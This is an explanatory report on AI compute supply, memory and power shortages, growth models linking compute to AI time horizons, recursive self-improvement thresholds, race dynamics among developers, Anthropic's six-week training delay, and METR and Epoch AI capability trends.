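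OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock only tripled in 2025. A developer can grow faster than the world total by taking compute that would otherwise have gone to someone else. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built for itself. This gave Anthropic about 300,000 H100 equivalents without requiring any new chips.

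This kind of growth has a limit. If a group of developers starts with a share *s* of the world's compute, and its compute grows by a factor *d* each year while the world's grows by *w*, its share after *t* years is

*s* × (*d*/*w*)^*t*.

Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, the two companies would have 51% after two years and 82% after three, and in the fourth year they would need more compute than exists.

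Developers could then grow only as fast as the supply. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would require capex to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $4 trillion by 2029. It considers this possible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. The companies haven't slowed much yet. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. However, spending grows faster than computing power when the price of renting it rises.

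### Memory, packaging, power and buildings

A finished AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds data to the processor quickly. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor production. They could get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but they already used nearly all the HBM and packaging, so more of those had to come from new production lines.

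Memory has been the tighter limit since 2025. The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM made up about $20 billion of the increase, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Much of that money bought more memory, since Nvidia's B300 carries twice as much as the H200. In 2026, however, a large part of the spending on memory has gone to higher prices.

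SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker, had 328% more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier and 632% more operating profit, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*. Its operating costs therefore rose by only about 63%, and roughly 90% of the extra revenue became profit. SK hynix could hardly have made four times as much memory for 1.6 times the cost, so most of the increase in revenue must have come from higher prices. The figures cover all its memory, including memory for ordinary servers and phones.

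Buyers can't expect the memory shortage to ease soon. SK hynix has effectively sold its output through 2029, and its long-term contracts with 14 large customers already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. It expects the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung has allocated all the HBM4, its current generation, that it will make in 2027. CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) quotes a Samsung executive who expects the next generations to worsen the shortage because they need larger chips with more layers. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines. Memory makers gain from scarcity, so they have a reason to predict that it will last, but some customers evidently believe them enough to sign contracts of up to five years.

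People who have nothing to do with AI also pay, because phones and laptops become more expensive to make as chipmakers move production from ordinary memory to HBM. Samsung expects worldwide smartphone shipments to fall by more than 10% in 2026.

Advanced packaging, which joins a chip's processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, limited production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that does most of this work, expanded its capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and the shortage eased. The investment increased output, but after a delay. Even without a shortage, a finished chip ships about 16 weeks after its processor is made and about eight weeks after it is packaged.

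Chips can't run until their data centre has electricity. Together, the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database can draw 20.4 gigawatts including cooling, almost twice New York City's peak demand. A developer that can't get a grid connection in time may install gas turbines and connect to the grid later. This is often worth the expense because the idle equipment would be so costly. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power. If this equipment lasts six years, leaving a one-gigawatt site without power for six months wastes about $2.2 billion.

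It is harder to establish how often a lack of power delays AI projects. Epoch AI counts only sites where construction has begun and completion looks likely, so its data contain little evidence about projects that local opposition stopped or that never got a grid connection.

Building an AI data centre takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Some stages have sped up. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months to put delivered hardware into service in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. A developer that can't wait for a new building has to rent an existing one, often at a high price. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of its successor, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025.

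All these shortages affect the price of renting a chip. The hourly price of an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that triples its budget while rents rise 30% gets only 2.3 times as much computing time.

### From computing power to users

More chips let a developer serve more people. The clearest evidence that a shortage of capacity limited use in 2026 is Anthropic's purchase of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter. Much of its revenue growth probably came from business adoption, because so many of its sales come through cloud marketplaces, where businesses buy most of their other computing services. However, extra compute doesn't necessarily go to serving customers, since Anthropic uses most of its compute for training and research.

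The capacity to run agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, has grown faster than chip counts indicate. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that this capacity had increased 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power in 8-bit operations had increased 2.6-fold. An agent repeatedly returns to the same long text, so the chips must store their earlier work and move it quickly between machines. SemiAnalysis describes how this strains memory and networking, which are not counted in H100 equivalents. Spending on memory may therefore add more capacity to run agents than the standard count shows.

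OpenAI has around one billion users. That figure counts a person who asks for a recipe the same as a programmer who runs agents all day, and it doesn't show whether either of them benefited, which would take studies of people at work. Token volumes are a better measure of how heavily people use AI. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and developers usually charge by the token.) But Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* explains that agents need 20 to 100 exchanges with a model for one task, so token volumes could rise 50-fold without people completing any more tasks.

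#### Lower prices for the same capability

Epoch AI estimates that the price of using a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level and the task. The Conffab speaker gives a fall of 10 to 100 times within six to eighteen months. Both ranges are too wide to be much use for setting a budget, but even the slowest of these declines is very fast.

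Cheaper hardware can explain only a small part of the decline in price. The usual 30% annual gain in chip performance per dollar would cut the price by less than a quarter, and chip rental prices rose in 2026. Most of the decline must come from smaller models that match older large ones, from better software and perhaps from lower profit margins. Investment contributes mainly by funding the research behind these improvements.

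Customers don't necessarily spend less when tokens get cheaper. Suppose answering a question takes 5,000 tokens at $10 per million, or 5 cents. A year later the price has fallen to $1 per million, but the customer now hands the whole task to an agent, which takes 50 exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. The task costs 50 cents, ten times as much as the old answer. The customer may still consider this a bargain if the agent replaces an hour's work.

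#### Subsidies, credits and startups

Investors' money could also speed adoption by letting developers sell below cost, though the available figures give only limited support for this. Anthropic's revenue far exceeds the cost of serving its customers. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. If half of that went on inference, inference cost about $8 billion, well below the company's revenue of $13.1 billion.

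OpenAI's 2025 revenue comes to about $13 per user, less than many subscribers pay in a month, so most users must pay little or nothing. Subscribers and investors subsidise these users. Some heavy users on fixed-price subscriptions may also cost OpenAI more than they pay, which a company-wide average would hide.

Evidence on cloud credits is weaker. A cloud company gives a startup free credit to use on the company's servers, hoping the startup will stay and pay later. This lets the startup try expensive models before it has revenue. Epoch AI's counts assign chips to owners and large users but don't separate compute bought with credits from compute bought with cash, so they can't show how much adoption is due to credits.

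Application startups such as Bites bring AI into particular trades. Venture investors fund their staff and their use of AI models until customers' payments cover those costs. In an AI developer's accounts, revenue from these startups looks the same as revenue from established companies that pay out of profits. Part of the rapid growth in AI revenue may therefore come from venture funding, and nobody outside the developers can say how large that part is.

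## Growth models: how much of the pace depends on spending

Spending, compute and AI capability have all grown quickly, but counts of chips can't show how much slower capability would have grown with less money. Economists study this with growth models, sets of equations that relate the inputs of a process to its output. They fit the equations to past data, change one input and calculate how the output changes.

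*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a short model of this kind for AI. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI systems' time horizon.

### From compute to time horizon

The model has four quantities: the time horizon *H*, training compute *T*, the compute *E* that researchers use for experiments, and algorithmic efficiency *A*. Effective compute is *A* × *T*, and the first equation makes the horizon depend on nothing else:

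*H* = *F*(*A* × *T*).

Here *F* can be any smooth function. Let ε be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Growth rates of multiplied quantities add up, so

growth of *H* = ε × (growth of *T* + growth of *A*).

The second equation describes how researchers find better algorithms. It comes from the economist Charles Jones's theory of innovation:

yearly gain in *A* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

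A larger λ means that extra experiments help more. A larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly as the algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

growth of *A* ∝ *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β.

If a developer runs more experiments, *A* grows faster at first. The better algorithms leave harder problems behind, though, so growth slows again unless *E* keeps rising. Growth is steady only when the top and bottom of the fraction rise at the same rate, which means

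growth of *A* = (λ/β) × growth of *E*.

At the recent pace of compute growth, algorithmic progress settles towards this rate within months. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of research compute, *T* and *E* both grow as fast as the total, and the equations combine into

growth of *H* = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute.

Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In the model, this can happen only if ε was also constant, so horizon growth is proportional to compute growth.

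Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β. Extra compute makes training runs larger and also helps researchers find better algorithms. On these estimates, the second effect is nearly as large as the first.

Over those years the horizon doubled every seven months. If compute growth halves, the doubling time becomes 14 months. (Halving a growth rate means halving the number of doublings: compute that grew fourfold a year would grow twofold.) The difference compounds, as an example with a starting horizon of one hour shows:

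| Research compute | Horizon doubles every | Horizon after two years | Time until the horizon is a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows on trend | 7 months | 10.8 hours | 4.3 years |
| Grows half as fast | 14 months | 3.3 hours | 8.6 years |
| Budget stays flat | about 32 months | 1.7 hours | about 20 years |

The last row extends the model to a developer whose budget stops growing. Chips would still provide about 30% more compute per dollar each year, and in OpenAI's record the horizon has grown at nearly the same rate as compute. If compute is the only limit on research, rising budgets therefore account for almost four-fifths of the horizon's growth, and cheaper compute accounts for the rest.

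### A test on two model families

Researchers can test one of the model's predictions without data over time. If they hold the algorithms fixed and change only the training compute, a log-log plot of the horizon against compute should be a straight line. The slope should be the same for different algorithms.

Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 suit a test because each family contains models of several sizes, trained with nearly the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the models' horizons from their benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted one slope to the resulting 30 data points, letting each combination of family and benchmark have its own starting level. The common slope explained most of the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

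The points level off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less training data relative to their size. Developers of the models in METR's record probably kept that ratio closer to constant. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, which raised R² to 0.949.

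A good fit over about four orders of magnitude of compute is encouraging, but two families are a small sample, and other theories would also predict a straight line. The test also covers only the link from compute to horizon, not the link from experiments to better algorithms, which accounts for almost half of the effect.

The same data imply that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by about 3.5 each year. This agrees with earlier estimates, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 2 to 37.

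### What a slowdown would delay

Whitfill and colleagues projected the horizon using OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. In this forecast, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029, as the old trend implies. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than the trend implies.

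Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown starts. Suppose compute grows on trend for three years and then half as fast. A milestone due in two years arrives on time. One due in four years is a year late, because the year's progress left when the slowdown starts takes two years. A milestone due in seven years is four years late.

The delays are longer if returns to compute diminish. Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a curve that flattens at larger scale, which matched the data slightly better (R² of 0.972). With this curve, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two. The straight-line projections may therefore underestimate the delay a slowdown would cause, provided the rest of the model is right.

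The main input to these conditional forecasts has changed, because OpenAI has raised its compute plans to $856 billion by 2030. It isn't clear how this affects the delay, since the model's results depend on how fast compute grows each year. If the larger budget still levels off after 2028, OpenAI would be ahead at first, but its progress would then slow in the same way.

### Compute, staff and AI researchers

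The equations leave out researchers, so in the model, doubling a developer's staff would have no effect on its progress. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues make algorithmic progress depend on both staff and experimental compute, with about two-thirds of the weight on staff. If OpenAI's workforce keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would then reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, lengthening the horizon's doubling time from seven months to about 13.

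That result is sensitive to hiring. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year. With threefold staff growth, and compute growing 3.3-fold a year before the slowdown, the same formula gives a reduction of about 35%, or a doubling time of roughly 11 months. Staff growth therefore softens the effect of a compute slowdown, though the effect remains large. A company that cut its compute budget would probably also hire fewer people, which would bring the reduction back towards 50%.

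AI systems that do research are a bigger problem for the model. Their number and quality rise as AI improves, so research labour could grow quickly without any hiring. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assumption and say their model holds only until it happens.

AI may have begun to speed up its own development. METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, which would be hard to explain if compute alone set the pace. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's overall range for the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times, and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from increasing further. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help most in choosing between the growth models. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked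 out. Should they be?* (2026) said the report "is missing too much." Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

Money remains at least as important when AI systems do the research, because they need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A developer short of compute would have to limit both its experiments and the number of AI systems it runs as researchers.

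It is still uncertain how well labour and compute can replace each other. Whitfill and another economist, Cheryl Wu, tried to estimate this from how developers responded to changes in the prices of both, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. As a cheap alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

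### When AI improves AI

People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a tool that helps to build its successor to an AI that builds its successor without people. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish several ideas that the phrase can cover. They call R&D automatable when AI can make improvements as good as human researchers' at the same cost, whether or not companies replace anyone. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI systems would keep speeding up progress even if staff, compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. In an intelligence explosion, capability would become infinite within a finite time.

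In the economic model, automated researchers, like human ones, run out of easy ideas, so progress speeds up only if their abilities grow faster than the problems get harder. Machines able to design better machines may therefore not cause an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that they unquestionably would.

The model expresses this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect the rate of further discovery directly, because researchers build on earlier work and have fewer easy ideas left. They also affect it through AI, because they make models more capable and those models do more research. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

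direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1.

Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms directly raises their yearly gain by 0.5%. It also raises capability by 1%, which raises the yearly gain by another 0.3%. The algorithms are then 1% better but their yearly gain is only 0.8% larger, so their percentage growth rate gradually falls. If the effect through capability were 0.6%, the yearly gain would rise by 1.1%, and growth would speed up with no extra money or staff.

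Estimates for older industries and for software put the direct effect below 1, so an acceleration would need help from AI's own contribution. To measure how strong that contribution would have to be, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. The last factor comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. With these values, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive.

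Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them about four times as productive. If they had gained nothing from the earlier model, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. This is well below the required 15%, which would have compounded to more than a ninefold gain over 16 points.

The fourfold estimate is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic says that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR infers from this that individual researchers are more than twice as productive, according to METR's *Notes*. A gain of exactly twofold would correspond to only about 4% per point.

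The threshold is as uncertain as the uplift. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. Using it in their formula roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Faster growth in research inputs, such as OpenAI's sudden increase in internal AI use, would raise the threshold again. Their conclusion that the loop is too weak to sustain itself is reasonable for the period up to mid-2026, but this other plausible estimate of algorithmic progress reverses it.

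The 9% is also an average over more than a year of releases, and the latest points may be worth more than the early ones. GPT-5 clearly helped researchers more than GPT-2 did. METR's measured speed-up at Anthropic does not show whether progress would keep accelerating if compute stopped growing, because AI can make research faster for a time without producing a lasting acceleration.

#### Growth spurts

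Even a real acceleration may stop. Suppose training consists of two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's cost to $5 million reduces the total from $100 million to $55 million. Cutting it by another factor of ten saves only $4.5 million more. Further progress then depends on the process that AI can't yet improve. Some methods also have a natural limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's speed can at most double its efficiency.

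Some experimental evidence supports this pattern. METR had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Improvements made by people cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. This is one small task, and better models may get further before levelling off.

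Companies that plan around AI should therefore be careful about extrapolating from a few months of rapid progress. Those months may be the start of a lasting acceleration, or progress may slow once the easiest problems are solved, and the two can look the same for a while. The gains may also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is most likely to accelerate first at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and much less in messier work.

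### How revenue feeds back into research

Money can strengthen a research loop that is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself. More capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more training compute and data to make the next models more capable. Revenue also pays for experiments and AI researchers, which lead to better algorithms. In the extended model, acceleration sustains itself when the strengths of all these loops add up to more than 1.

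By the rough calibration above, the research loop has a strength of a little under 0.6, so the revenue loops would need to supply the remaining 0.4 or so. For example, if a 1% gain in capability raised revenue by 0.8%, and 1% more training compute and data together raised capability by 0.5%, the revenue loop would have a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones well. Cunningham and colleagues leave the revenue loops out of their calibration, partly because they expect those loops to work more slowly than the research loop.

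The same equations apply to a single company or to a whole economy. The loop is already working at the company level, since Anthropic has been spending its fast-growing revenue on more compute. A whole economy is harder to change. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Investment in compute would eventually have to slow if it grew much faster than the economy that pays for it.

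In the simple form of the model, revenue turns into compute without delay. In practice, because of lead times, revenue earned in 2026 may not pay for working chips until 2028. Investors can shorten the wait by funding compute before the expected revenue arrives. They still finance most of the developers' budgets, so the speed of the loop depends partly on their confidence.

### Better algorithms may need larger scale

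In growth models, compute and algorithms are usually separate factors that multiply. If that were right, a developer with a fixed number of chips could keep improving its models through research alone. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found evidence against this. Better pretraining methods had reduced the compute required by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year at frontier scale. Over five years, these rates compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold. If so, much of what looks like algorithmic progress appears only in large training runs.

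Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where min means the smaller of the two. With *T* = 10, improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Improving them further, even to 1,000, achieves nothing. If the developer then doubles its compute to 20, capability rises fourfold to 400, because it can finally use some of the methods that its researchers had already found.

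In such a world, cutting the compute budget would also stop most algorithmic progress, and AI researchers could not make up for it. A later jump in compute would produce an unusually large jump in capability, which is another way steady research can lead to uneven progress.

The evidence also fits a less restrictive explanation. Developers have been increasing compute every year, so their researchers have looked for methods that work at large scale and had little reason to look for others. If compute stopped growing, they would presumably look for methods that suit smaller training runs, as university groups already do. The historical data can't show how well they would succeed. The estimate that rising budgets account for almost four-fifths of progress covers a period when researchers expected more compute every year, and during a long shortage they might find ways to make progress with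 less.

### Why competition makes developers go faster

A developer's best speed depends on what its rivals do. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers and investors, but if all developers slow down together, none loses ground to another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, likewise warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives.

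Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the argument with three competing developers, each of which decides what share of its compute to use for making AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Faster research brings profits sooner and improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three companies.

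A month's delay is worthwhile for a developer if it reduces the danger by enough. Gan calculates how large the reduction has to be:

- Under a common rule, the three companies only have to make up for receiving their profits a month later. The discount rate is 0.25% a month, so the danger must fall by 0.25%.
- A developer that decides alone considers only its own third of the potential loss. The required reduction is three times as large, or 0.75%.
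- The commercial prize adds 7.5%, because a developer that delays gives its rivals a better chance of winning. The total is about 8.3%, or 33 times the figure under a common rule.

The choices that result are far apart:

| | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They decide alone, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
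| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These probabilities follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan chose the contest's strength so that racing developers would use exactly 50% of their compute for research. If racing carried a 25% risk instead, the racing requirement would be about 7 times the cooperative one rather than 33 times. For takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months, no contest strength reproduces the assumed race. The gap between racing and cooperating remains under most of these changes, but its size depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can check yet.

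Restraint by one company achieves little in the model. If one developer cuts its research to the cooperative level, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of compute. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, and that drop is about a quarter of the improvement a common rule would bring. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so the developers in the model keep racing.

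In Gan's model, total compute doubles every six months, and developers choose how to divide their compute but not how much to buy. The reasoning about the prize also applies to spending, even without a risk of catastrophe. A company that builds an extra data centre may win customers from a rival, which benefits the company but not the industry as a whole. If every company reasons this way, they can all spend more than they would if they decided together. Some of the extra money only raises the price of scarce memory and chips. Capital expenditure may therefore keep rising even when each company would prefer that everyone spent less.

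Developers would still face some of the pressure without rivals, because better models also attract new customers and open new uses. The race model leaves ordinary sales out of the developers' goals, so we can't use it to separate this motive from the fear of losing to a competitor.

### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will use the time to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions), and will extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to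 improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

Outsiders can't confirm the length of the delay, since they never saw the original schedule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. This makes it more likely that the delay is real, because false statements to investors carry legal risks. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, the disadvantage that Gan's model describes.

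The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay to the start of one training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Several things can make the effect on later capabilities much smaller than the initial delay.

Most research doesn't have to wait for the run. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and at the developers that Denain and Wu studied, final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research compute. Researchers can use the six weeks to find better methods, which will improve the delayed model. Anthropic will probably also have more chips in January than it had in November, so it could make up some of the lost time by training faster.

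Gan's equations give an estimate of how much these effects matter, though the AI Futures Project used its own model. A developer's capacity for research grows about 2.8-fold over the 18-month takeoff as its compute increases. If it stopped all capability research for the first six weeks, it would make up the missing work at the end, when it works 2.8 times as fast, and the takeoff would finish about 15 days late. If it instead cut the compute for capability research by 30% during those weeks, the delay would be about two and a half days. This is less than 30% of 15 days because research output in Gan's equations falls by a smaller percentage than compute does.

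Competitors reduce the effect further. If another company would have reached a dangerous capability first, a delay at Anthropic doesn't change when that capability arrives. Lifland welcomes Anthropic's decision but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks a slowdown that long would probably need an international agreement.

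## Capability measurements: whether progress has been steady

Whitfill and colleagues built their growth model on data from 2019 to 2025, when the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Newer measurements show faster progress, but they differ on when it sped up and by how much.

### Epoch AI's test for an acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four metrics. Two were the Epoch Capabilities Index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which rises in a straight line when the horizon grows exponentially. Epoch AI built the other two, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code under tight restrictions.

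The researchers fitted eight curves to each metric. A single straight line stood for constant progress. Another candidate had two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. A third could bend once, at whatever date suited the data. The remaining five curve upwards, some gently and some steeply. The steepest is the hyperbola

*y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*),

which becomes infinite at the date *t*₀.

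A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers scored the curves on later data. They fitted each curve to the releases up to a certain date, measured its errors over the following six months, then added another observation and repeated this. Frequent releases can also look like faster progress, so to check for this they drew lines between successive record-setting models and scored the curves on every day in between.

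On the Epoch index, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

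The study is strong evidence that progress sped up, but it can't give a reliable new rate. For each of the three metrics, several of the upward curves predicted well too, and their long-term forecasts differ widely. Suppose an index is rising by 14 points a year. If that rate stays constant, the index gains 28 points in two years. If the rate steadily increases by 4 points a year each year, it gains 36. After six months, though, the two paths are only half a point apart, too little to notice when each new model scores a few points above or below the trend.

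### How METR's doubling time fell

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon in March 2025, and METR's first trend had it doubling every seven months. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the trend again:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
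| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both sets of tasks show faster growth when it is measured from a later starting date. The new tasks also make growth since 2023 look faster, although the models had not changed. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes on the old tasks to 3.5 on the new ones, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214, so the ratio between them increased from 26 to 61. Over the 29 months between the two releases, the old tasks imply a doubling every 6.2 months and the new tasks imply one every 4.9 months.

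METR considers the new set better, mainly because it has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. People had completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions, and METR estimated the times for the rest. By May 2026 this set, too, was nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

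In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) moved to longer and harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and put the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, so the horizon doubled about 4.75 times in 20 months, or once every 4.2 months. Measured from GPT-5 in August 2025, it doubled every five months. These simple comparisons mix different sets of tasks, which may be why they show slower growth than METR's fitted trend, but both show clearly faster growth than the old rate of one doubling every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would have reached only about seven hours.

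A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do everything a professional does in 27 hours. METR's times come from skilled contractors who are new to the task, and an employee who knows the project would usually be faster. The 50% success rate is also an average over very uneven results. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

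#### How far to trust the trend

Measuring AI progress by how long tasks take humans may have exaggerated part of the acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with task length. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

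GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour in early 2025. Models therefore crossed the easy stretch in the years when the trend steepened, so some of the acceleration was probably an artefact. Fithian's result can't explain the growth since March 2025 in the same way, because all of that growth was above 30 minutes.

Errors in the human completion times affect individual models' time horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. A systematic error in the times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not check from the data whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which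 would bias the doubling time itself.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 169 after its release that month, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, raised the record to 174. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take more than four months, but this one took about two.

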